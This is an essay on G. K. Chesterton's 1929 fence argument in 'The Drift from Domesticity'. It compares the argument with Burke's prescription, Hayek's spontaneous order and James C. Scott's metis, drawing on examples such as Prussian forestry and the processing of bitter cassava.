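# Chesterton's fence: the 1929 passage and its relation to Burke, Hayek and James C. Scott

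## What was Chesterton arguing in 1929?

Chesterton's fence is the rule that you may not remove an institution until you can say what it is for; once you can, you may be free to remove it. The name comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton (1874–1936), who imagined two men arguing about a fence across a road. Most people now meet the idea as a one-line proverb. It invites comparison with Edmund Burke's defence of inherited institutions against the French Revolution, the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of social orders that nobody designed, and the political scientist James C. Scott's account of practical knowledge that people cannot easily write down. One difficulty with the comparison is that somebody built Chesterton's fence for a reason, whereas nobody designed many institutions, and many of the people who keep them going could not say why they do.

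Chesterton made his living as a journalist and also wrote novels, verse and the Father Brown detective stories. He became a Roman Catholic in 1922. The fence appears in "The Drift from Domesticity", an essay in *The Thing* (1929), which collects thirty-five short pieces, including the introduction. Most of them are Catholic controversy, and the "thing" of the title is the Catholic faith. In *A Book of Essays Rightly Called The Thing*, a review for the Catholic journal *Blackfriars*, B. D. described Chesterton's method as the "gentle art of cancelling out", in which he takes two complaints against the Church and shows that they cannot both be true.

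It is uncertain where the fence essay, "The Drift from Domesticity", first appeared. The Society of G.K. Chesterton states in *Lecture 57* that he wrote the essays for Catholic publications. That cannot be true of all of them, because *What's Wrong*, an online catalogue of his periodical writing, traces one to the American magazine *Forum* in February 1929 and another to T. S. Eliot's *Criterion* that April, neither of which was Catholic. The catalogue has no entry for the fence essay, but it also leaves out *G. K.'s Weekly*, which Chesterton edited, so an earlier printing there is quite possible.

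### Two reformers at a gate

In *The Thing*, Chesterton uses a fence as a simple example of any institution or law. A "more modern type of reformer" sees no use in the fence and proposes to clear it away. A "more intelligent type of reformer" refuses and tells him to go away and think. If he can come back and say what the fence is for, the second reformer tells him, "I may allow you to destroy it".

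Both men are reformers. The one who refuses objects to the other's reason for removing the fence, which is only that he doesn't see its use. He doesn't defend the fence or say what it is for, and he may not know. He says only that he "may" allow its removal once the other man understands it, so understanding the fence is a condition for removing it but doesn't settle whether it should be removed.

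The argument behind the refusal runs roughly like this:

1. Somebody put the fence there, and had a reason for thinking it would do somebody good.
2. Nobody can judge whether that reason was a good one without knowing what it was.
3. When something made by people like ourselves looks meaningless, we have very probably overlooked something.
4. So a person who sees no use in the fence is not yet in a position to remove it.

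Chesterton argues by elimination that someone built the fence for a reason. It did not grow there, sleepwalkers did not build it, and escaped lunatics probably didn't either. He claims only that the builder thought the fence would be "a good thing for somebody", which is as true of a landlord's barrier across a common path as of a rail at a cliff edge.

The argument depends more on the step from "it looks pointless" to "I have missed something", which assumes that the builders were people much like us. A reformer might answer that they were fools. Chesterton jokes that folly then "appears to be a hereditary disease", which the reformer has presumably inherited. His point is fair, since any general reason to distrust the judgement of the dead is also a reason to distrust one's own. It does not answer a more modest reformer, who thinks the builders were as clever as anybody but knew less about,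 say, drains or infection. Still, a reformer who can say what the builders believed and where they went wrong has already done the thinking that Chesterton demands.

Even if all of this is true, the rule does not quite follow. If nobody can judge a fence without knowing the reason for it, then nobody can judge that it ought to stay, either. The rule also needs the premise that wrongly removing something usually does more harm than wrongly delaying its removal, or is harder to undo. For an actual fence this is doubtful, since anyone with posts and a hammer can put it back. Chesterton never states this premise. He comes near it at the end of the essay, where he complains that the family house is falling down "brick by brick" because nobody remembers what bricklaying was for. If the knowledge disappears along with the thing, rebuilding is hard, which is a reason for caution.

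In the paragraph after the dialogue, Chesterton allows a reformer who knows the fence's history to conclude that its purposes were bad, that they "have since become bad purposes", or that the fence no longer serves them. Any of these conclusions can justify removing it. He rules out the reformer who "simply stares at the thing as a senseless monstrosity". This paragraph resolves an absurdity in the dialogue, where the reformer must say that he sees the use of the fence before he may destroy it. Read literally, that condition would mean that useful fences could be removed but useless ones never could.

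His two examples of people who pass the test are saints who were also rebels. Joan of Arc knew why women wore skirts, and so had the best right to go without one. St Francis, who gave up his home and goods to beg, "did sympathise with the feast and the fireside". Both understood the convention from living with it rather than from looking it up, which suggests that Chesterton would accept much less than a documented history. But neither abolished anything for other people, and it seems reasonable to ask less of someone who makes an exception of herself than of someone who pulls down a gate that others use. Chesterton does not distinguish the two cases. He ends with a Duchess who sees no reason not to play leapfrog and a Dean who finds no canonical objection to standing on his head, and he tells them to work out what principle they are breaking and then go ahead with his blessing.

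### The household

The fence stood for the family home. Chesterton thought people attacked the household because they "cannot see it at all", and that most had no theory about it. In his examples, one person has a grandmother who talks nonsense, another has an Uncle Gregory who is a fool, and each drifts away from family life because of a private irritation.

He puts part of the blame on Henrik Ibsen, "a very powerful dramatist and an exceedingly feeble philosopher". Nora, the heroine of *A Doll's House*, leaves her husband and three children at the end of the play. Chesterton jokes that she complains of being unfit to look after children and then gets as far from them as she can to study them. The joke is good, but it reads the play poorly. Nora says that her father and then her husband have kept her as a doll, and that she must educate herself before she can educate anybody else. She has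 been married for eight years and has a definite view of whose purposes the institution serves. By Chesterton's own rule, she looks much more like Joan of Arc than like the man who wants to clear away the gate.

He begins his positive case by questioning the novelists and journalists who write about the rights of the young. If Mr Jones, Junior, is free from the start to disregard Mr Jones, Senior, why is the father not free to disregard the son? If they are only "two free and equal citizens", then one is sponging on the other for fifteen years, and it is hard to see why Senior should pay for the food, the clothes and the roof. This is the cancelling-out that B. D. noticed, and it works against any writer who wants to abolish the duties on one side only. But it proves less than Chesterton needs, because a parent's duty may rest on the baby's helplessness, and on the parent's having brought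 it into the world, rather than on any bargain. The duty would then still hold even if the grown child owed nothing in return. The example does show that the relation "may be equality, but is certainly not similarity".

Some reformers hoped to get round this by having the State take over the role of parents. Chesterton replies that they imagine an endless supply of officials, and of salaries to pay them. Somebody would have to tutor the tutors, and in practice "one harassed person has to look after a hundred children". Parents do the same work out of natural affection. Replacing them with paid officials is like hiring men to turn a mill wheel when wind or water would turn it for nothing. The argument is strong against replacing parents entirely, but it has little force against a school or a nursery, which takes over for part of the day and relies on parents for the rest. It also leaves out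 the hours that parental care takes, which in 1929 were usually the mother's.

Chesterton's boldest claim in the essay is that people are freer at home than in the hotels, clubs and communal settlements that other writers had presented as an escape into freedom. He argues that the home "puts a larger number of people in supreme control of something" than big organisations do, because there are more parents than policemen, politicians, hotel proprietors or heads of big businesses. A hundred bank clerks work under one discipline and then go home to a hundred different rooms. Pleasure outside the home is no freer than work, because it follows fashion. A girl who likes short skirts and a powdered nose "will find the world organised for her", while a girl who wants her hair down to her heels would do better to wear it that way at home. Punishment is also more flexible at home. If Tommy takes a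 silver thimble from a work-basket, his mother can ask whether he did it for fun or for spite, but if Tomkins takes one from a shop, the court must apply the rule for shoplifters.

Chesterton is counting rulers here, but their number doesn't show how free their subjects are. He recognizes this problem and answers that children will always be subject to somebody and do best under people who naturally love them, though he admits that not every family shows such sympathy. But a mother who is free to be lenient with Tommy is also free to be cruel to him, without the trial that Tomkins gets.

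Chesterton nonetheless writes that the family "stands in need of considerable correction and reconstruction". He is even willing to consider its destruction, provided that people decide on it "in a philosophical fashion" and do not let it happen by neglect.

### Origin and present function

Chesterton's defence of the household does not match his rule about the fence. The rule requires a reformer to know how an institution arose and "what purposes it was supposed to serve", which means knowing why somebody first set it up. Yet Chesterton also calls the family "far older than all its records", in which case nobody knows how it arose, and thinking will not reveal it. The reason he then gives for the family, the one he "began this essay by demanding", is that parents raise children better and more cheaply than officials could, and that homes leave room for individual taste. Those are claims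 about what the household does now. Chesterton does not remark on this shift from origin to present function.

From the start, Chesterton moves between a fence's present use and the purpose it was built for. The man at the gate has to see "the use of it", but a paragraph later he has to know its history. The use and the original purpose are often the same, but not always. Suppose a farmer put a gate across a lane to hold cattle, the cattle are long gone, and the gate now slows cars outside a school. A reformer who has studied the history can truthfully report that the gate no longer serves its original purpose, get permission to remove it, and take away something the children need. Someone who has watched the traffic for a week would know why the gate matters without ever having heard of the cattle. Chesterton's verdicts all concern the purposes for which people built the fence, and he gives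 none for a fence that has acquired a new use.

Chesterton's argument is therefore a better test of what to keep if it leaves out how an institution began. A household can feed children without anyone having designed it to, and a reformer can learn a good deal about what it does by looking. But Chesterton expected the fence to have a hidden use because someone had a reason for putting it there. If nobody designed an institution that looks pointless, it may really be pointless, an accident or a leftover. The fence passage gives no other reason to presume that old, undesigned things do something useful.

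Chesterton does not think that anyone decided to abolish the household. In his account, it is dissolving through a multitude of separate acts, "from a divorce to a picnic party", by people who do not know what they are undoing. But if an institution can dissolve that way, it could also have formed that way, so his remark that the fence "did not grow there" may be false of families, though it is true of fences. There is also no reformer to follow his rule of learning an institution's use before removing it. Someone going on a picnic is not deciding whether to abolish the family, and could fairly say so if asked to explain its use first.

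It is also unclear who gave the gatekeeper his authority. He forbids the demolition and decides whether the reformer's answer is good enough to allow it, but he doesn't have to explain the fence's use himself. If he profits from the fence, he can keep rejecting answers while the delay harms the people shut out by the fence. In a household, a wife who wants to leave might have to satisfy a husband who would rather she stayed.

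Chesterton would have rejected that picture. In the essay the man and the woman are king and queen together, and in *What's Wrong with the World* (1910) he had gone further, calling the woman "an autocrat within small compass". On that view she is the gatekeeper. *Domesticity*, in First Things, reprints a passage from the same book in which he admits that she "drudges in the home" but says he cannot conceive what people mean by calling the work trivial and dreary. This is awkward for him, because by the reasoning he applies to fences, a man who cannot see the point of a complaint ought to go away and think. A fairer rule would still require the reformer to find out what the fence does, but would also require the gatekeeper to find out whom it hurts.

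### Chesterton's politics

Chesterton's position differed from ordinary conservatism. He had attacked Burke in print, disliked both parties, and wanted a reconstruction of the family that was partly economic. In the essay's closing paragraph he asks for private property "distributed with sufficiently decent equality" for households to entertain one another. This was distributism, the programme that he and his friend Hilaire Belloc promoted against both capitalism and socialism. Most families would own land, a workshop or some other means of living, which in the England of 1929 would have required undoing many existing arrangements, including some physical land boundaries.

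Chesterton was just as impatient with people who defend whatever exists. In a column for the *Illustrated London News* of 19 April 1924, reprinted in *Chesterton on Checks and Balances* (First Things, 2010), he divides the modern world into Progressives, whose business is "to go on making mistakes", and Conservatives, whose business is "to prevent mistakes from being corrected". By the time the revolutionist repents of his revolution, he says, the traditionalist is already defending it as tradition, and each new blunder becomes "a legend of immemorial antiquity". This raises a problem for the fence rule. Recent blunders were made for a reason too, so the rule protects them as much as it protects the family until someone works out what the reason was. Chesterton's best answer is probably that this does not take long with recent blunders. He wanted people to own up to them. In *Fancies versus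 Fads* (1923) he had asked for a kind of reform "that might more truly be called repentance", on the model of a thief who has to admit that he has been a thief.

Chesterton (1908), in *Orthodoxy*, his account of how he came to Christian belief, had already explained why things left alone do not stay the same. A white post that nobody touches soon turns black. Anyone who wants it white must keep repainting it, so preserving the old colour takes a constant revolution. The example complements the fence, because repainting depends on somebody knowing that the post is meant to be white. Similarly, a household that survives without anyone able to say what it is for is already decaying.

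*Orthodoxy* is also the source of "the democracy of the dead", Chesterton's idea that tradition gives our ancestors a vote and so limits the "arrogant oligarchy who merely happen to be walking around" (quoted by the Society of G.K. Chesterton in *The Cult of Progress*). *G.K. Chesterton*, in Miller's Book Review, treats this idea as the foundation of the fence. But the two arguments are different, and the older one works better for the household. The fence argument requires you to discover the builder's reason, whereas a vote counts even if the voter never explains it. If a hundred generations lived in families and mostly went on doing so, that is some evidence in favour of families, even though none of those generations founded the institution and few people in them could have given Chesterton's reasons for it. The evidence is weaker where people had no choice. Many of the dead, including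 wives and servants, lived in households they could not leave, and Chesterton, who opposed giving women the vote, offers no way to tell their consent from their resignation.

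## Did Burke and Hayek make the same argument?

Edmund Burke argued that the dead have a share in government more than a century before Chesterton argued for giving them a vote. Burke (1729–1797), an Irish-born Whig politician, had sympathised with the American colonists, so many people expected him to welcome the French Revolution. Instead, he attacked it in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He described the state as a partnership of the living, the dead and the unborn, in which the living are only "temporary possessors and life-renters" and have no right to wreck what they inherited.

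### Burke on what already works

Burke used "prejudice" to mean a judgement inherited from custom that people hold without working out the reasons afresh, not bigotry. He wrote that the English cherish their prejudices "because they are prejudices", and cherish them more the longer they have lasted. He thought each person's private stock of reason was small, so people do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations, and of ages".

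Burke wanted thinkers to look for the "latent wisdom" in a prejudice, which sounds like Chesterton's gatekeeper sending the reformer away to think. But Chesterton's reformer looks for the reason so that he may be free to remove the fence. Burke's thinkers find the reason and keep the prejudice, because he thinks a reason alone doesn't move people to act, while a habit works at once in an emergency. This argument works well for honesty or courage, but less well for a tax or a voting system, which nobody operates by reflex. Burke also says that these thinkers "seldom fail" to find the wisdom they look for, but clever people can find a reason for almost anything, so their success is poor evidence that the wisdom was there.

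Prescription is Burke's principle that long and accepted possession or use gives an institution a right to continue. He took it from property law, and in the *Reflections* he used it against the French National Assembly's seizure of Church lands. He had already applied it to government in 1782, in his *Speech on the Reform of the Representation of the Commons in Parliament*, which he drafted but never delivered. William Pitt the Younger had moved for an inquiry into the House of Commons, where thinly populated old boroughs had two members each and large new towns had none. Some reformers complained that the House no longer matched the theory behind it. Burke replied that the House had never been based on a theory. Such a government, he wrote, "never was the work of any Legislator". Learned men had drawn their theories from it afterwards, he argued, so it was absurd to condemn the House for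 departing from them.

Chesterton presumes in favour of the fence because somebody built it for a reason, whereas Burke presumes in favour of the House of Commons, which nobody designed, because the nation has "long existed and flourished under it". For Burke, an institution's age and the fact that it works tolerably well count in its favour, even when no one can say why it works.

Burke told those who called the constitution a bad one to "look to its effects". He asked whether Warwick, which had members of Parliament, was any richer, happier or freer than Birmingham, which had none, and whether Cornwall's roads and prisons were better than Yorkshire's. Chesterton doesn't require his gatekeeper to defend the fence by its effects. But comparing two towns cannot reveal a harm that the system does to both. The constitution also survived when Parliament gave Birmingham two seats in 1832.

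Burke cared much less about how an institution began. Long usage, he wrote, "mellows into legality governments that were violent in their commencement". He granted that the French monasteries had an element of superstition. But he could not forgive statesmen who gained the monasteries' large revenues and fifty thousand disciplined men and could think of nothing better than to pension off the monks and sell the land. The founders had wanted prayers, but Burke was quite willing to find the monasteries another public use, just as he would have accepted the old cattle gate outside the school.

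Burke also supplies a premise that Chesterton left out, that wrongly destroying something is worse than wrongly keeping it. "Rage and phrenzy will pull down more in half an hour", he wrote, than foresight can build in a hundred years. He argued that other valuable things grow around an old institution and suffer when it goes, so whether to abolish a monastery is a different question from whether to found one. The effects of a change may also take longer than a lifetime to appear, he thought, and a state's prosperity may depend on "obscure and almost latent causes". He therefore asked for "infinite caution" before pulling down an edifice, but only if it has served society's common purposes "in any tolerable degree for ages".

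Burke's caution allowed for reform. He held that a state "without the means of some change" has no means of preserving itself. His model was the Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II but kept the hereditary monarchy, and so confined the change to "the peccant part", the part at fault. He liked small steps because a reformer can watch the effect of each before taking the next. This offers a way to reform something that nobody fully understands, whereas Chesterton's rule requires the reformer to finish thinking before he changes anything. But small steps fit badly with Burke's own warning about slow effects, because a reformer who takes a step every five years will learn little from them if the harm takes fifty years to show.

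### Paine and Wollstonecraft reply

Paine, in *The Rights of Man* (1791–2), attacked the authority that Burke gave to the dead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Paine* calls it the most widely read pamphlet of the British reform movement in the 1790s. Burke had quoted the Parliament of 1688, which crowned William and Mary and submitted "themselves, their heirs and posterities" to the new line for ever. Paine replied that English law did not let a parent, a master or Parliament itself bind a person's freedom beyond the age of twenty-one, so no Parliament could bind everyone who came after it. He called "governing beyond the grave" the most insolent of tyrannies. He allowed that old laws remain in force, but only because the living could repeal them and have not.

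Paine was right that Burke said the English had renounced the right to choose their kings, for themselves and all their posterity. Burke could answer that he was describing a moral limit, since he admitted that it is hard to set any bounds to Parliament's bare power. But his advice about the old edifice doesn't depend on the dead having any authority, because people can learn from earlier generations without obeying them. Paine's living generation may repeal any law it likes, but it still has to decide whether repeal would be wise. Most Britons in 1791 had no vote, which weakens both Paine's idea that people consent to a law by not repealing it and Burke's description of the constitution as the "deliberate election of ages and of generations".

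Mary Wollstonecraft had replied sooner, in November 1790, and her objection is harder to answer. She argued in *A Vindication of the Rights of Men* that if people must revere whatever is ancient, then "the slave trade ought never to be abolished", since their forefathers sanctioned it. Hunt (2025) points out that the first edition said only "it", meaning slavery, and that Wollstonecraft named the trade in the second edition that December. She also saw that a custom's survival proves little, because "ignorance and mistaken self-interest" can consolidate it. Ivy, she wrote, can look beautiful while it destroys the trunk that supports it.

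Burke did not accept the conclusion. He was quiet about abolition in the *Reflections*, but Hunt records that in 1791 he voted in the minority with William Wilberforce to end the slave trade. It is less clear that his principles allowed him to reject the conclusion. He did write that justice is "the great standing policy of civil society", and he believed that it binds even a sovereign Parliament. Yet he then immediately argues that it is unjust to ruin people suddenly when the law has long encouraged their way of life. He was thinking of monks, but a Bristol slave trader could have made the same argument. Burke's test of judging institutions by their effects does not help either. He wrote, "If the people are happy, united, wealthy, and powerful, we presume the rest", but he was not counting the enslaved people on the ships. Burke needs justice to override prescription in such cases, and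 he gives no rule for when it does.

Chesterton's rule works rather better for the slave trade. It lets a reformer destroy an institution once he can state its purpose, and any abolitionist could say what the slave trade was for.

### Chesterton against Burke

Chesterton did not think of himself as Burke's heir. In "The Empire of the Insect", a chapter of *What's Wrong with the World*, he recalls once calling Burke an atheist and defends the remark, though he concedes that Burke believed in God. He objects that when the French revolutionaries appealed to an eternal justice above all local custom, Burke answered with "the argument of evolution", that people must fit themselves to their institutions as animals fit themselves to a climate. The novelist Laurence Sterne had written that God tempers the wind to the shorn lamb. According to Chesterton, Burke the "iron evolutionist" thought that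 "God tempers the shorn lamb to the wind", so that the lamb either dies or learns to like standing in a draught.

Some of Chesterton's criticism of Burke is unfair. He has Burke declare that he knows nothing of the rights of men but something of the rights of Englishmen, which looks like a paraphrase from memory. In the *Reflections*, Burke praises the Petition of Right of 1628 for claiming English liberties as an inheritance and not on abstract principles. But he also says that the rights of men are "not impossible to be discerned", and he puts all power under an "eternal immutable law". On the charge of adaptation, his record is mixed. In the undelivered speech, he compares the constitution to "a vestment, which accommodates itself to the body", meaning that it adapts to the people. Later in the same speech, however, he supports Chesterton's charge when he writes of the social order that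 "it is made to us, and we are made to it", and asks why the reformers do not demand another body and another mind as well.

Chesterton and Burke disagreed more deeply about who understands an institution. Chesterton wrote in the same book that when things stop working, "you must have the thinker", someone with a doctrine about why they ever worked. He gave the example of a badly broken aeroplane, which needs a professor or, in extreme cases, its inventor. Burke wanted to call in "the farmer and the physician, rather than the professor of metaphysics". Chesterton's view suits a fence, which had an inventor, while Burke's suits a field or a body, which people learn to manage long before anyone can explain it.

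Chesterton may still have borrowed from Burke despite his hostility, since people do borrow from writers they attack. But his hostility makes "lineage" a poor word for a likeness that later readers noticed. Hayek, by contrast, openly claimed Burke as part of his own tradition.

### Hayek's undesigned orders

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist, came to the subject through a dispute about central planning. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is never all in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this month, and an estate agent knows which opportunities will be gone within days. Most of this knowledge would be out of date before it reached a planning office, and much of it would be lost when it was compiled into statistics.

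Hayek uses the example of tin. If a source of supply fails, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. Manufacturers who can manage with less tin turn to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive, so the people who use those begin to use less too. Hardly any of them know what happened to the tin, and they don't need to. Each looks only at prices and his own business, yet together they behave much as if they all knew about the shortage.

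Hayek called such a result a spontaneous order, one that comes from many people's actions without anyone designing it. In the 1940s he also gave the example of a footpath over rough country. The first walkers each choose their own way, but trodden ground is easier to walk on, so later walkers follow it until there is a single path. Nobody planned the path, so it makes no sense to ask what its maker had in mind, but it is still useful, and a farmer who ploughed it up would soon hear so from the people who walked it.

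So Hayek denies Chesterton's premise that somebody had a reason, and he needs another ground for thinking that undesigned things are useful. For the path, each walker's convenience is enough. For moral and legal rules, he relies on selection in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). Different groups come to follow different rules, often by accident or for false reasons. Groups whose rules help their members work together prosper, and others copy them, join them or lose ground to them.

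Suppose the people of a village keep their promises to strangers because they believe a god punishes oath-breakers. Merchants prefer to trade there, the village grows rich, and its neighbours adopt the custom. A reformer who asks the villagers what the rule is for will hear about the god. If he doesn't believe in the god, he could pass Chesterton's test by showing that the rule rested on a mistake, and then drive away the trade by abolishing it.

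The example favours Hayek's argument because merchants are free to go elsewhere and they reward honesty. Groups also spread by conquest, and slave-holding societies lasted for thousands of years even though slavery did not benefit the slaves. A useless rule can also spread alongside a useful one. If the same god had forbidden the villagers to dig wells, the neighbours might have copied that rule too. Each villager would also gain by cheating while the others stayed honest, so something has to keep him to the custom, such as fear of the god. A reformer who removes that fear must put something in its place, and knowing this is more useful to him than knowing where the rule came from.

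Hayek accepted a good part of this. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* he allowed that law judges have built up case by case can run into a dead end, and that some of its rules may be very bad. He wrote, as Wollstonecraft might have, that one side had largely shaped the law between master and servant and between landlord and tenant, and that legislation had to correct it.

Hayek recommended criticizing inherited rules one at a time, judging each by the others. Nobody can judge all of them at once from outside, but a critic can show that one conflicts with the rest. Suppose a legal system enforces contracts made by adults but does not let married women make any. A critic can object that the exception contradicts the principle without knowing who introduced it or why. This method is close to Burke's repair of the faulty part, and it requires less historical knowledge than Chesterton's. It works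 badly where the rules are consistent and cruel, because a thorough caste system contains few contradictions to point to.

In *Why I Am Not a Conservative*, the postscript to *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) explained why he did not simply defend what is old. He argued that a liberal valued long-established American institutions mainly because "they correspond to the ideals which he cherishes", and less for their age. He thought conservatives admired free growth only after it had ended. If today's customs come from people who once tried something new, forbidding novelty stops the process that made those customs worth having. In most of the world, he wanted "a thorough sweeping away of the obstacles to free growth".

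Hayek nevertheless placed himself in Burke's political tradition. He wrote that Burke "remained an Old Whig to the end" and would have shuddered to be taken for a Tory, and he ended the essay by calling himself an Old Whig too. But the two disagreed about morality and religion. Burke thought that "no discoveries are to be made, in morality" and was resolved to keep an established church, whereas Hayek held that neither moral nor religious ideals are proper objects of coercion.

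Burke and Hayek therefore made different arguments, although both believed that an institution can hold more knowledge than anyone in it can state. Burke trusts an institution with a long and tolerable record, even if the law has always protected it from rivals. On Hayek's reasoning, that protection undermines the record, because a rule that nobody was free to abandon has not had to compete with alternatives.

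### Is a regulation a fence?

Some defenders of the regulatory state have used Chesterton's fence against the free-market economists who usually admire it. They argue that regulations exist for reasons, and that anyone who wants to repeal them should first find out what those reasons are. Kevin Corcoran replied on Econlib in December 2022 that economists who rely on public choice theory, which applies economic analysis to politics, have already met Chesterton's requirement. In his account, the theory holds that lobbyists obtained most regulation to protect themselves at the public's expense.

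This is a correct reading of Chesterton. But a general theory of why regulations get written doesn't explain why a particular one was written, and even a shabby origin doesn't settle what the rule does now. The studies of regulation's effects that Corcoran cites are better evidence. The economist Ronald Coase, who edited a journal that published a long series of them, recalled that almost all found that regulation had raised prices or made products worse. Clifford Winston of the Brookings Institution reached a similar conclusion about economic regulation but made an exception for environmental protection, which he thought had probably done more good than harm. An exception that large is a reason to examine the rules one by one. One of Corcoran's readers instead concluded from Coase that government could "blindly roll back" a century of regulation and leave people better off. Chesterton's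 objection applies to that proposal, which would remove a great many rules without examining any of them.

Another reader objected that lobbyists can capture a repeal as easily as a regulation. Corcoran largely agreed, saying that much so-called deregulation only substitutes new rules that favour special interests. The same reader asked whether public choice economists must then reject what Burke and Hayek said about laws that evolve with a society. Corcoran answered that the regulations these economists study are not the kind of law Burke and Hayek meant.

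He can reasonably cite Hayek, because an agency writes a regulation deliberately and enforces it on everyone at once, so no rival rule gets a chance to beat it. A regulation also fits Chesterton's fence better than the family does, because somebody did put it there and the files may show why. Burke is harder to cite in support, because prescription depends on long use, however an institution began. Colleges, insurance contracts and whole careers may now depend on a licensing rule that lobbyists wrote fifty years ago, and Burke would want to know what would happen to them if the rule were repealed.

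## What does James C. Scott's metis add?

The files on a regulation may show why officials wrote it, but they rarely show what people do each day to make it work. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James C. Scott made these unwritten practices central to his explanation of why large plans fail. Scott (1936–2024) was an American who had spent much of his career studying peasants in Southeast Asia. He began by asking why states always seem to be at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, hill farmers and runaway serfs. He concluded that a state can do little with people it cannot find or count.

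Legibility is Scott's term for the simplification that lets a central authority see, count and manage what it governs. Fixed surnames, standard weights and land registers make a population more legible. Scott shows how this can help in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, an essay for Cato Unbound (2010). People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Other nearby towns also have Durham Roads, so a driver injured in a crash cannot direct an ambulance just by saying "the Durham Road". The state's name for the road, Route 77, avoids this confusion.

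High modernism is Scott's term for strong confidence that planners can redesign society from above on scientific lines. He distinguished it from science itself, because the planners he had in mind took their schemes on faith and often judged a city or a farm by whether it looked orderly.

### The German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood because heavy felling had degraded the old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden. Foresters had been dividing each forest into one plot for each year a tree took to grow, and cutting one plot a year. The plots held unequal amounts of timber, so nobody could predict the revenue.

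Johann Gottlieb Beckmann found a better way to count trees. His assistants walked abreast through a sample plot, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree, and put a nail of the matching colour into every tree they passed. From the nails left over, he could work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and a forester with their tables could estimate the yield of a whole forest from his desk.

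Until then the foresters had only measured the forest, but now they began changing it to match their tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted trees of one age in straight rows, mostly Norway spruce or Scotch pine. An unskilled crew could manage such a forest with a few rules. Peasants lost grazing, food and medicinal plants, but the timber was excellent. A crop could take eighty years to mature, and the first one reversed the decline in the wood supply and was so profitable that there was little effort to restore the mixed forest.

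The second crop grew badly. According to a forestry study Scott quotes, the damage took about a century to show clearly, and production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first crop had apparently lived off soil the old forest had built up. By clearing away underbrush and dead wood, the foresters had removed the litter that fed the soil and the habitat of many animals that helped renew it. Pests that lived on spruce now found it everywhere. Foresters later put up nest boxes for the missing birds and had schoolchildren tend ant colonies.

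The loss compares later spruce with earlier spruce, so it does not show that the old forests, which were already failing, would have produced more timber. The case is still hard for Chesterton's rule, because nobody had put the dead wood there and so there was no builder's reason to discover. A forester who tried in 1790 to work out the use of rotting logs would probably have found none, and eighty years of good timber would have seemed to prove him right. The peasants might not have corrected him. They knew what they took from the forest, but Scott gives no sign that they knew how it kept its soil fertile. The forests are better evidence for Burke's warning about slow and hidden causes than for the value of local knowledge.

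### Knowledge that people cannot state

Scott has better evidence for local knowledge in the work-to-rule strike, in which employees follow every written rule and do nothing beyond their job descriptions. Production slows drastically. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, workers gave up the quicker procedures they had devised and returned to the ones the engineers had specified, knowing that the work would be slower and its quality lower. If the rulebook fully described how the factory ran, following it would do no harm. A reformer could therefore learn the reason for every rule and still not know about the unwritten practices the factory depended on.

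Scott calls the missing part metis, practical knowledge that people gain from local experience and find hard to write down as rules. The word is Greek, and Homer's Odysseus was famous for his metis. A captain who can cross an ocean hands his ship to a pilot at the harbour, because the pilot knows the local sandbars and currents. The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott had already distinguished technical knowledge, which a cookery book can contain, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use.

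Some metis is easier to put into words than others. According to legend, Squanto, a Native American, told English settlers to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear, a rule that works whether spring comes early or late. Scott retells a medical-school story about a physician whose skill was harder to explain. Around 1900, this physician could recognise early syphilis by examining a patient. Laboratory tests confirmed his diagnoses, but he could not say how he made them. His hospital had two other doctors watch him for several weeks, until they all realised that he was responding to a slight tremor in the patients' eyes.

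The story may be embellished, but it shows a gap in Chesterton's advice to go away and think. The two doctors discovered the tremor by watching the physician, which they did because his results were good. Thinking would not have revealed it, and asking him had already failed. A hospital that allowed only methods its doctors could explain would have lost this one.

### Bitter cassava

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich describes a practice whose purpose is even harder to discover. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints a long excerpt from the chapter. Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that people eat across the tropics. Its bitter varieties contain compounds that release cyanide. These protect the plant from insects, so it yields well on poor soil, but they can poison anyone who eats it unprocessed.

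The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into fibre, starch and liquid. Grating breaks open the plant's cells, which lets an enzyme begin to release the cyanide, and washing carries much of it off in the liquid. They boil the liquid to drive out the cyanide, then drink it. The fibre and starch sit for two more days, losing more cyanide, before the women bake them. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on this work.

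Suppose a mother wants to save some of that time. She reasonably concludes that the process is meant to remove the bitter taste, tries leaving out steps, and finds that boiling alone removes it. Boiling also prevents the vomiting and stomach trouble that would have warned her. In Henrich's account, the family falls ill years or decades later, because small doses of cyanide do their damage slowly, and by then nobody would think to blame the cassava. Her neighbours cannot warn her, since the full process works and they have hardly ever seen anyone poisoned. Henrich calls such a practice causally opaque, meaning that the people who follow it cannot readily tell what its steps do. He thinks it developed over generations as people copied healthier and more successful families, much as Hayek thought that groups copied useful rules.

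The cognitive scientists Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, checked this with Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich used. Dufour told them that the final wait improves the bread's texture and gives it a sourdough taste that the Tukanoans strongly prefer. The early steps are the hard work, and they obviously help by removing bitterness and preventing immediate sickness. The wait takes time but little effort. The women may therefore have an ordinary reason for every step, although Mercier and Morin concede that the women could have acquired the taste by growing up with the bread.

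This correction weakens Henrich's case for blind faith in tradition, but it strengthens the objection to Chesterton's rule. A reformer who asks why people wait will be told, clearly and honestly, that waiting makes better bread. If he does not care for sourdough, he has passed Chesterton's test and can shorten the process, which leaves more cyanide in the food.

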